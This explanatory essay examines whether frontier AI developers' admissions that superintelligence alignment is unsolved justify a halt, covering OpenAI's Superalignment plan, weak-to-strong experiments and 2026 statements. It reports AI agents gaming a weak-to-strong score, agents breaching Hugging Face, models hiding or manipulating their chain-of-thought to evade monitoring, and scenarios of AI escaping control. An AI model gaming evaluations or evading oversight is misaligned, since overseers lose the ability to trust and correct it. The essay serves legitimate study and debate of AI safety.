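# AI developers' admissions that superintelligence alignment is unsolved, and their use as evidence for a halt

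## What is the argument from developers' own admissions?

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gave its reason for forming a new research team: "Currently, we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI." People at several companies building advanced AI have since made similar statements, some of them stronger. Campaigners who want governments to stop the development of more capable AI cite these statements as evidence for their central premise, that developers do not know how to control what they are trying to build. They conclude that governments should not let developers build it.

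The campaign group PauseAI argues in a leaflet that governments should enforce a worldwide pause because the heads of every major AI company have warned of the danger, controlling AI is an unsolved research problem, and nobody has a serious plan. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants an international halt, reasons the same way in a memo, *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. The memo begins with OpenAI's 2023 passage, then cites the extinction warning signed by the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and finally refers the reader to a case for regulation.

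Superintelligence, in this debate, means an AI system much more capable than humans across most intellectual work. Some definitions are stricter. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition for a prohibition, describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. In 2023, OpenAI used the word instead of "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to stress a much higher level of capability. Its admission that alignment was unsolved was therefore about a future system, and could be true even if ChatGPT behaved perfectly well.

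Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend and act on acceptable values, including when nobody is checking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), separates the two in *An Alien Mind*. Goal alignment is whether the AI tries to do the task it is given. Value alignment is whether it holds to a set of principles when its instructions conflict or its situation is unfamiliar, and this is what he usually means by the long-term problem.

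Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. An admission here is a public statement by one of these labs, its leaders or its staff that alignment is unsolved or that their work could cause catastrophe. The word is a little misleading because it suggests reluctance. OpenAI made its best-known admission in a recruitment notice, where it also called the problem tractable and said it was optimistic about solving it.

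### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Frontier developers say that the alignment of superintelligence is unsolved.
2. They know the matter best, and they have reason to say otherwise.
3. So it is unsolved.
4. The same developers are trying to build superintelligence.
5. Building it unaligned risks catastrophe.
6. So development should halt.

The quotations establish step 1, which is only a claim about what people have said. Step 2 is about the people who said it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* says that those giving the warnings can see the pace of progress better than anyone else and also have the most to gain from carrying on. That would make an admission a statement against interest, which is more credible because it goes against the speaker's own interests. Critics who regard the warnings as marketing deny that they harm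 the speakers' interests, and if the critics are right, that half of step 2 fails.

Step 3 follows fairly well from the first two, but it rests on expert testimony and is open to dispute. Some researchers now think the field is most of the way to a solution, a view that Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes and rejects. Calling alignment "unsolved" also leaves open how hard it is. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* takes seriously the possibility that alignment is as difficult as the Apollo programme, but doubts that it is as difficult as the P versus NP problem in mathematics. A problem as difficult as Apollo can be solved with enough time and money.

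There is plenty of testimony for step 4. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "Before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company." The campaign group ControlAI quotes this in *AI Industry Leaders*, its collection of such remarks. The statement establishes what the company intends, but it is weaker evidence that the company will succeed, or of when.

There is also a gap between steps 4 and 5. The labs say they want to build superintelligence, but none says it wants to build unaligned superintelligence. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) calls it obvious that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly. Chris Lehane, also writing for OpenAI, said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI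 systems independently produce more capable successors, until it is safe. A developer who expected to solve alignment in three years and reach superintelligence in ten could sincerely repeat the 2023 sentence and see no reason to stop.

The argument therefore needs the premise that superintelligence will probably arrive before the solution does. MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write openly in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that developers are not on track to solve alignment first. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has come close to conceding the point, and his remark supports the argument more than the 2023 sentence can. In a September 2026 post quoted by Axios, he wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to" solve the problem.

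Many developers accept step 5, but they have less authority on it. A lab knows whether it has an alignment method, but nobody has built a superintelligence, so labs are not obviously better placed than outsiders with good arguments to predict what an unaligned one would do.

Nothing that developers say about the state of their research can establish step 6, because it is a claim about what ought to happen. It depends on how much risk is acceptable, whether anyone can enforce a halt, what the halt would cost and whether something milder would do. Scher and colleagues argue for their answers separately:

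- They hold that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against far less likely and far smaller disasters.
- They think a halt must cover every country, since the United States pausing alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.
- They concede a long list of costs, among them lost benefits from AI, some added risk of authoritarian power, the loss of the American lead and damage to financial markets.

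A reader can accept everything up to step 5 and still reject one of these, which is roughly Pachocki's position. He thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other people's AI, and he ends by asking for slower, coordinated development with more safety work. A campaigner can quote him in support of step 1 but not step 6.

### Why human supervision may not scale

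When OpenAI said in 2023 that superintelligence alignment was unsolved, it gave a reason that outsiders can assess without trusting the company. It expected that people would be unable to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Developers train current models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This depends on people being able to tell good output from bad. Suppose a model writes two versions of a bank's security software, one sound and one with a hidden way in, and the code is too intricate for the reviewer to find the flaw. The reviewer rates them equally, or prefers the flawed one because it reads more cleanly. Training then does nothing to remove the flaw and may reward it.

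OpenAI added in a footnote that other assumptions could fail too. Models might behave well in training but not in use, or they might learn to detect and undermine supervision. Either could happen even if every human judgement in training were correct.

How far research can solve the supervision problem is an open question, but one experiment offers some evidence. In the experiment, which Anthropic describes in *When AI builds itself*, agents running on its model Claude worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were measured by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, the result did not transfer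 cleanly to production-scale models. Measuring the gap also required known correct answers, which people would lack when supervising a superintelligence on problems beyond them.

### Four kinds of admission

Collections of quotations tend to run together statements that make quite different claims.

- No method exists. This is OpenAI's 2023 statement, and it concerns a system well beyond those of its time.
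- Current methods are insufficient for the next steps. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He was talking about the models that labs will train soon, and about speed.
- The tools for checking are weakening. OpenAI's main bet for verifying alignment has been chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning to detect bad intentions or plans. Pachocki reports that the company can rely on it less and less. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can now do more without writing any reasoning down.
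- Catastrophe has probability X. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% within the next decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 25% in 2025 for things going "really, really badly", according to ControlAI.

The famous statement that no method exists supports step 3 and little else. Pachocki's statement about the next steps is less sweeping, but it is arguably more useful to a campaigner because it bears on timing, where the argument needs more support.

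Reports that the checks are weakening rest on evaluations, so outsiders could in principle repeat the work. They also give reason to discount later reassurances, because a good test result is weaker evidence of safety when developers can see less of what a model is planning. A Google DeepMind employee quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* described a related gap, writing that developers can test whether an AI behaves well but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

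The probabilities are relevant only to step 5, and they do not all measure the same thing. Hubinger's figure is for human extinction within a stated period. Amodei's wording has no time limit and would cover disasters in which the AI did what a malicious person told it to do. It is a mistake to count his 25% as evidence that alignment is unsolved, because someone could give that number and still think alignment is fairly easy.

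### Four kinds of demand

The word "pause" has come to cover at least four policies.

Pacing means slowing capability progress, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In September 2026, Altman wrote that pacing does not mean stopping, but that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC7, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). That month, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), state lawmakers similarly called on the labs to coordinate their pace while alignment work catches up.

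A fixed-term pause stops development for a set time. The standard example is the pause proposed in a March 2023 open letter, which called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

The Future of Life Institute's petition, which its newsletter was promoting by October 2025, would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The first condition is close to the standard OpenAI set in 2023, when it said it would count superintelligence alignment as solved only once the evidence had convinced the machine learning and safety community.

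Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), a co-founder of MIRI, declined to sign the letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called instead for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs.

Of these, the conditional halt fits the argument best, since it would last exactly as long as step 3 stayed true. The fact that the problem is unsolved doesn't imply that a pause should last six months. An indefinite ban needs a further claim, such as that the problem is unsolvable or that no one could be trusted to certify a solution. In practice, a conditional halt can amount to an indefinite ban. PauseAI (2024) wants a pause until people know how to build such systems safely, and adds that if alignment turns out to be unsolvable, nobody should ever train them.

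Treating these demands as the same changes what the developers appear to have endorsed. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier (quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Fortune (2026) reported that the company was "urging an industrywide pause". A post on the forum LessWrong objects to this kind of reading in its title, *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*. MIRI writes in its memo that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have voiced support for "a coordinated halt", which is stronger than anything in Anthropic's sentence or in Altman's remarks on pacing.

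The labs do talk about stopping. Lehane wants international standards for when development should "slow or stop", but that is not a call to stop now. The open letter that more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed in July 2026 is not one either. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, and Mowshowitz, who endorsed the letter, stresses that it was not a request to change the pace at the time. The signatories disagreed about what the tools were for. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who also signed said he was not in favour of stopping.

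## What did OpenAI say in July 2023, and what became of its plan?

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, published *Introducing Superalignment* on 5 July 2023. They were to lead the new Superalignment team together. They thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human disempowerment or extinction, and they admitted that OpenAI had no way to steer or control such a system.

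OpenAI concluded that its current alignment techniques "will not scale to superintelligence" because they depend on human supervision. This goes further than admitting that it had no solution, since a company without a solution could still be on course to produce one with its existing methods. Sutskever and Leike ruled that out and said the problem needed scientific breakthroughs.

Most of the announcement is about how they meant to get them.

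### The plan

The goal was to solve the core technical problems of superintelligence alignment in four years, by July 2027. Sutskever and Leike wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and run it on vast amounts of computing power. It would help align a somewhat more capable system, which would help align the next, and so on up to superintelligence.

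Leike said in 2023 that he did not know how to align a superintelligence and that perhaps nobody alive could work it out. But he thought aligning the next generation of models was a much easier problem that people could solve. He reasoned that an aligned AI as capable as those people could solve it too.

OpenAI divided the work on the first automated researcher into three parts:

1. Develop a training method that works on tasks people find hard to judge. AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems, an approach called scalable oversight. The team would also study how models extend what they learn from supervised tasks to tasks nobody can supervise.
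2. Validate the resulting model, by automating the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
3. Stress-test the whole process, by deliberately training misaligned models and checking that the techniques catch the worst kinds of misalignment.

The plan is circular because the automated researcher may itself be misaligned. If it is, it may recommend methods that don't work, or that favour it, and people will have to notice. Leike accepted that this was a danger and that bad human research sometimes goes undetected for decades. But he argued that judging research is generally easier than producing it, so people could check a system at roughly their own level even though they could not check a superintelligence. That is plausible for the first step. At later steps, people would be relying on AI systems to check their successors, and an early mistake that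 went unnoticed could undermine all the later work that relied on it.

### What the quotation leaves out

Sutskever and Leike called their goal incredibly ambitious and said they might fail, but they considered the problem tractable and were optimistic that a focused effort would solve it. OpenAI's reasons were that some ideas had shown promise in preliminary experiments, the metrics for progress were getting more useful, and researchers could study many of the problems on existing models.

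The optimism is consistent with the admission, since an unsolved problem can be tractable. But it matters for the halt argument, which depends on superintelligence arriving before the solution. Sutskever and Leike hoped to have the solution by mid-2027 and thought superintelligence could come by the end of the decade. On those dates, the solution might well come first. Anyone who cites them as experts on the state of the field should mention that they expected to solve the problem. A campaigner can reply that they knew what methods OpenAI had in 2023, whereas their optimism was a forecast, and forecasts deserve less trust. That seems right, but the campaigner then needs other evidence that superintelligence would arrive first.

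In footnote C of the announcement, OpenAI set convincing the machine learning and safety community as the standard for success. Its own word or a good score on its own tests would not be enough. The standard is demanding because that community includes people who think current approaches are hopeless. It is also vague, since OpenAI named no panel or procedure and did not say how much dissent would count as failure.

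OpenAI also wrote in the footnote that it hoped the findings would let the company and the community "plan appropriately" if the team could not reach very high confidence in its solutions. It did not promise to stop training more capable models.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

In December 2023 the team published its first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). The team wanted to study the supervision problem experimentally, but nobody had a superhuman model for people to supervise, so they had a small model stand in for the human supervisors and a large model for the superintelligence.

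They started with tasks that had known correct answers. They trained the small model on some of these answers and had it label fresh examples, which it did with plenty of mistakes. Then they trained the large model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

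PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (best possible score − supervisor's score)

The student is the large model trained on the supervisor's flawed labels, and the best possible score is the one the same model reaches when trained on correct labels. Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student gets 75%, and the best possible score is 90%. The student has closed 15 points of a 30-point gap, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

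The student's training rewards it for copying its supervisor, mistakes included, so it is not obvious why the PGR should ever be above 0. Burns and colleagues suspected that a large model has already learned many tasks well from its earlier training on text, so the labels only have to indicate which task to do.

They ran the experiment on models from the GPT-4 family, whose training compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude, and students almost always beat their supervisors. By how much varied a lot:

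- On 22 language datasets, covering things like ethics, common sense and sentiment, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 (OpenAI's model from 2019) supervised it. The team then changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. This raised the figure to nearly 80%.
- On chess puzzles, the smallest supervisors produced a PGR close to zero, while supervisors nearer the student's size could produce more than 40%. For a given supervisor, a larger student recovered less of the gap. Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size helped, which gives some support to the idea of aligning each system with the help of the one before.
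- The third task was to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Here the student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. Some extra training on the text of the conversations improved this by about 10 to 20 percentage points.

The poor result on the third task matters most for the 2023 admission because predicting human preferences is a central step in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the task used data from ChatGPT's training. The researchers concluded that simple human supervision would not be enough to align superhuman models. They worded this slightly more gently than the July announcement, writing that the method "will likely scale poorly" without additional work.

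*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also gives two reasons to think that the real problem is harder than the experiment. First, future models will be very good at predicting what people say, because they learn from human writing, so they may copy human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. Second, GPT-4's training text probably included most of these tasks, done at a human level. No text shows superhuman performance in the same way, so a superhuman model's knowledge may be harder to draw out. The team also checked its methods against correct answers many times while refining them, although it held back GPT-4 and about half the language tasks until late in the project.

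The paper is clearer than footnote C about what might convince other researchers. The team thought that, beyond high benchmark scores, researchers would need experiments closer to the real problem, methods that scale, and an understanding of exactly when and why those methods work.

When OpenAI released *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), it offered $10 million in grants for outside research on superhuman alignment. The paper's summary repeats the company's admission that "we still do not know how to reliably steer and control superhuman AI systems," and also says that progress on the problem is easier than ever.

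*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower limits on the student's errors in classification tasks. For the effect to occur, the supervisor must generalise well and its confidence must match its accuracy. The student must also not train on the supervisor's labels for too long, or it starts to learn the supervisor's mistakes. This is only mildly encouraging, because a superintelligence's human supervisors might generalise poorly and misjudge their own accuracy on problems far beyond them.

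### The end of the team

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in the same week of May 2024, and the company dissolved the team a little over ten months after announcing it. According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Sutskever had voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, then publicly regretted it, and never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement.

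Leike explained his decision in public. According to Fortune (2024), he said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point". He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He did not say that the research had failed or that the problem had turned out harder than he expected.

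According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said that it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its research organisation, a change that had begun weeks earlier. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. In a longer response, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach built on rigorous testing and tight feedback. Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models under development, and less on theoretical work to make future, more powerful models safe. If so, OpenAI had changed its approach as well as its structure, because the Superalignment team existed to work on systems that nobody had built yet.

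One argument for the reorganisation was that safety researchers may have more influence working alongside the people who train the models than in a separate group. Google and Meta had also spread their safety staff across the company. The journalist Aaron Holmes took this argument seriously in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. Axios reported the critics' view that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions.

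Fortune (2024) reported that Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu had also left OpenAI by late August. Counting Sutskever and Leike, at least five of the weak-to-strong paper's twelve authors had left.

### The missing 20%

OpenAI had promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to that amount. They said its regular quarterly budgets fell far short, and that senior staff routinely refused its requests for extra graphics processors between budgets. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike had made the same complaint under his own name. The sources disagreed mainly about whether the trouble began before or after the attempt to remove Altman. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share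 at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

In the summer of 2024, US senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it planned to honour the commitment (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). OpenAI answered that it did. On 1 August, Altman wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company".

OpenAI is right that the 2023 announcement did not promise all of the compute to one team. OpenAI called the team its chief research bet and expected many other teams to contribute. But it did reserve the compute for superintelligence alignment, which it described as additional to its existing work on misuse, bias and the safety of models like ChatGPT. If that existing work counts towards the 20%, OpenAI has changed its promise.

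The original wording also makes it hard to prove a breach before July 2027. One source told Kahn that the team never learned how to calculate the 20% figure. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it in the final year. The pledge also covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it gets easier to meet as the company's total supply grows. The reports do show that the team set up to solve the problem did not get the resources it asked for while it existed.

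### The automated researcher in late 2026

OpenAI kept pursuing automated research after the team ended. In autumn 2025, it set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and it is aiming for a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached the first goal by its own measurements. An intern in this sense is a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

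Judging by the figures, OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on these systems but still have to steer them. By mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in the research organisation. Yet over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. A full automated researcher would need to go well beyond this. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

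The purpose has also broadened. The 2023 plan was for an automated *alignment* researcher, and Leike insisted at the time that his team was not trying to build a system good at machine learning research in general. He expected others to build one anyway, and saw his job as making it trustworthy enough to use for alignment. OpenAI now wants a system that advances both deep learning and alignment. It argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. That is true, but the same system can also speed up the capabilities that alignment has to keep up with. OpenAI concedes that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace, and that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (Constantin, 2026) notes the coincidence that he called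 for slower development the same day.

The most direct test of the original idea has come from Anthropic, where Leike and Kirchner now work. Both worked on the experiment in which Claude agents far outdid two human researchers on the weak-to-strong problem, though without a clear gain on a production-scale model. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a small open model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise another with 4 billion. The agents developed their methods on chat data, and the researchers then tried the best two on other subjects. One recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The other recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse.

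The agents also cheated. On mathematics problems, one found that the most common answer was usually correct and had the student choose it, ignoring the supervisor. On a coding task, an agent ran the programs it was meant to judge and read off the results. The researchers caught the cheating and disqualified these entries. Wen and colleagues found that limiting how often agents could submit answers stopped the cheating only when the limit was very tight.

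In 2023, Leike worried that an automated researcher might persuade people that a bad technique was good. These agents were apparently trying to raise a score, with no sign of a wider plan, but they would have had a similar effect on anyone who trusted their results. People could still understand what the agents had done, but Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) warns that this may not last. It also stresses that the team chose a problem with a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack.

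### A deadline of July 2027

Sutskever and Leike described a gap in OpenAI's knowledge and a plan to close it by a set date while the company kept developing AI. They did not offer their admission as a reason to stop. OpenAI now appears to be behind that schedule. Its target for an automated AI researcher is eight months after the date by which the automated alignment researcher was supposed to have helped solve alignment, and its September 2026 post includes no new date for solving alignment itself.

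If July 2027 passes without a solution that convinces the wider field, that won't show the problem is insoluble, or even that the plan was bad, since OpenAI broke up the team in its first year and apparently never gave it the promised compute. But OpenAI's optimism in 2023 was conditional on "a focused, concerted effort", so anyone who cites it as a reason to let development continue has to show that somebody is making such an effort.

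## What have developers admitted since then?

OpenAI's 2023 statement was about a system that nobody had built. Since late 2025, developers have increasingly admitted problems with their current practice of giving AI systems a growing share of the research that produces more capable AI.

In November 2025, OpenAI warned in a company statement that superintelligent systems could pose catastrophic risks. According to Rediff's *OpenAI WARNS Of Superintelligence Risks* (2025), it recommended shared standards among frontier labs, public oversight proportionate to capabilities, and reporting by labs and governments on AI's effects. In a second company statement that December, OpenAI said recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers did not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

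In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the risks of AI. He compared the arrival of powerful AI to a rite of passage and tried to begin a "battle plan" against its dangers. He also wrote that he believed deeply in humanity's ability to prevail.

### Anthropic on pausing

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and that the length of task AI models could reliably complete was doubling roughly every four months. They considered three futures plausible: progress might stall, AI might automate most of the research while people kept choosing its direction, or AI systems might start building their successors by themselves. They thought the evidence pointed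 to the second.

If that happens, Anthropic wrote, whether and how the alignment problem gets solved is "something we are least certain about." The models might be good enough at research to find solutions that people have missed, or wise enough to stop if they can't find any. But the occasional misalignment in today's models could compound as each generation builds the next, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. Favaro and Clark added that people might fail to build the tools to tell which of these was happening.

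This admission is more conditional than OpenAI's in 2023, which said flatly that the company had no solution. Favaro and Clark said they could not predict whether one would be found in a particular future. They were more definite about what Anthropic would do, writing that if developers had a reliable way to check on one another, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause," provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

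Favaro and Clark also explained why nobody could do this yet. Several well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and somebody would have to decide what triggers the pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes. Training runs are also far easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but they thought this would mostly change which company was in front. Anthropic's condition for pausing therefore depended on what its competitors did, not on how badly alignment research was going.

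OpenAI's public tone was still quite different. Four days later, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) introduced the company's plan by comparing AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s.

### The employees' letter

The lab employees who signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in late July acknowledged a real risk that automated research would push capabilities "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems." Many were senior, including Amodei, Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, Google's vice-president for AI safety and alignment.

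Both former leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team also supported *Pacing the Frontier*. Leike signed it, and a later version, with 1,386 signatures, includes a comment from Sutskever. He wrote that "the problem statement is real," but that pacing would work only if it was international, and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

The signatories spoke for themselves. OpenAI was more guarded in a response quoted by NDTV, saying that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement." Less than six weeks later, its chief scientist wrote that that point was close.

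### Pachocki's diagnosis

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In an interview that day, Altman said that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" and that the situation called for caution (Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026)). Three days later, OpenAI published *An Alien Mind*.

Pachocki's essay is more than a personal view but less than a formal company policy. He wrote it in the first person, and much of it is his own opinion. But he signed it as chief scientist on OpenAI's website and made commitments in the company's name, including one to "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed."

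Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment (trying to do the task) from value alignment (holding to principles). This distinction helps explain how models can get better at following instructions while the long-term problem remains unsolved. A smarter model works on more abstract problems, in settings less like its training, some of them with many other AIs. Developers cannot be sure that its principles will carry over, and Pachocki considers this the fundamental challenge of alignment. He adds that future models must keep human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them. This is hard to test because a test is a kind of supervision.

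Labs have two main ways of training models to behave well, and he thinks both are brittle:

- Developers can reward aligned behaviour while a model practises tasks. A grader, usually another AI, compares the model's actions with a written specification or "constitution" and sets the reward accordingly. This can work very well in the average case, but it depends on which situations the training covered. When OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, they kept to a rule against manipulating people. They still did other things that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them.
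- Developers can also build on what a model has already learned from human writing, by giving it examples that encourage good behaviour or by steering it towards a well-behaved character. The trouble starts with further training on very hard objectives. The model can learn to reason in a motivated way, keeping its decent-sounding thoughts but bending them until they permit whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

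The second weakness is awkward because training on hard objectives is one way labs make their models more capable. Pachocki did report progress, calling Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But he worries that alignment could improve with every model and still fall behind if general intelligence improves faster.

Pachocki also wrote that researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalisation and are unlikely to develop one soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. The weak-to-strong team said in 2023 that researchers would need to understand exactly when and why their methods work, and by Pachocki's account they still do not.

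Without such a theory, developers have to check how each model turned out, and he thinks the ability to check is arguably more important than the training methods. This is why the decline of chain-of-thought monitoring matters so much to him. The method works only if developers don't reward or penalise the written reasoning. Training a model only on its results gives it no direct reason to hide a bad plan, but if developers start penalising bad thoughts, the model may learn not to write them down. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to protect it from this kind of pressure.

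That protection is weakening, which is one of Pachocki's three reasons for relying on the method less. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, so it can no longer keep its training entirely away from the reasoning. The other two reasons are that models are getting better at manipulating their written reasoning and at working without it. He attributes the ability to work without it to improvements in pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns to predict text.

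His essay gives no figures for the decline. He thinks the problems may be solvable. OpenAI is working on monitors that can also access a model's internal activity, and he hopes that a better understanding of training will make the written reasoning easier to trust. He expects that until then, a lack of confidence in monitoring will increasingly hold back AI progress.

This reasoning led him to conclude that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs had shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce the standards.

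The wording is loose enough that a lab could agree with all of it, slow down a little and carry on. Pachocki himself wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He stressed that he did not think it was right for the field collectively to greatly accelerate such research.

### A resignation and two replies

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there and at OpenAI over the previous three years. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" and asked other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

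Coxon's best-known claim, posted on X, was that AI's developers, his colleagues among them, "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade." He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said that many executives and senior researchers played down the risk in the press to sound sensible, but told him in private that they were afraid (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)).

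He had left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation," as he put it in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). That makes it harder to dismiss him as a salesman, but it doesn't make him an authority on whether the fears are correct, and the claim people quoted most was that they are real.

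Two current employees backed Coxon up almost immediately. In his reply, Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right, admitted that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and said he believed the company was trying its best.

Hubinger's admission is worse than OpenAI's in 2023. Sutskever and Leike had no solution, but they had a plan, with a deadline and a division of labour. Three years later, Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, said his company did not have even a plan. He presumably meant a plan he would expect to work, since Anthropic has plenty of alignment research under way, including the experiments with automated researchers. He made the statement in a reply on X and not in a company publication, but probably no other employee is better placed to know.

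His doubts were about future models, so good behaviour from today's models does little to answer them. In his earlier essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he called most current language models "pretty well aligned." He also compared the values that Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, would reach on ideal reflection with those a median human would reach. He thought the choice would be close, and that he would probably pick Claude's.

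Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, replied at more length and said he was speaking for himself. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that could "nudge" them, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors. He also said more senior employees were generally more concerned. This is only his impression, but it counts against the idea that the alarm comes mainly from junior staff who don't know the company's plans.

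Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described in a personal essay how AI agents might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. He thought a "genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act," Axios reported.

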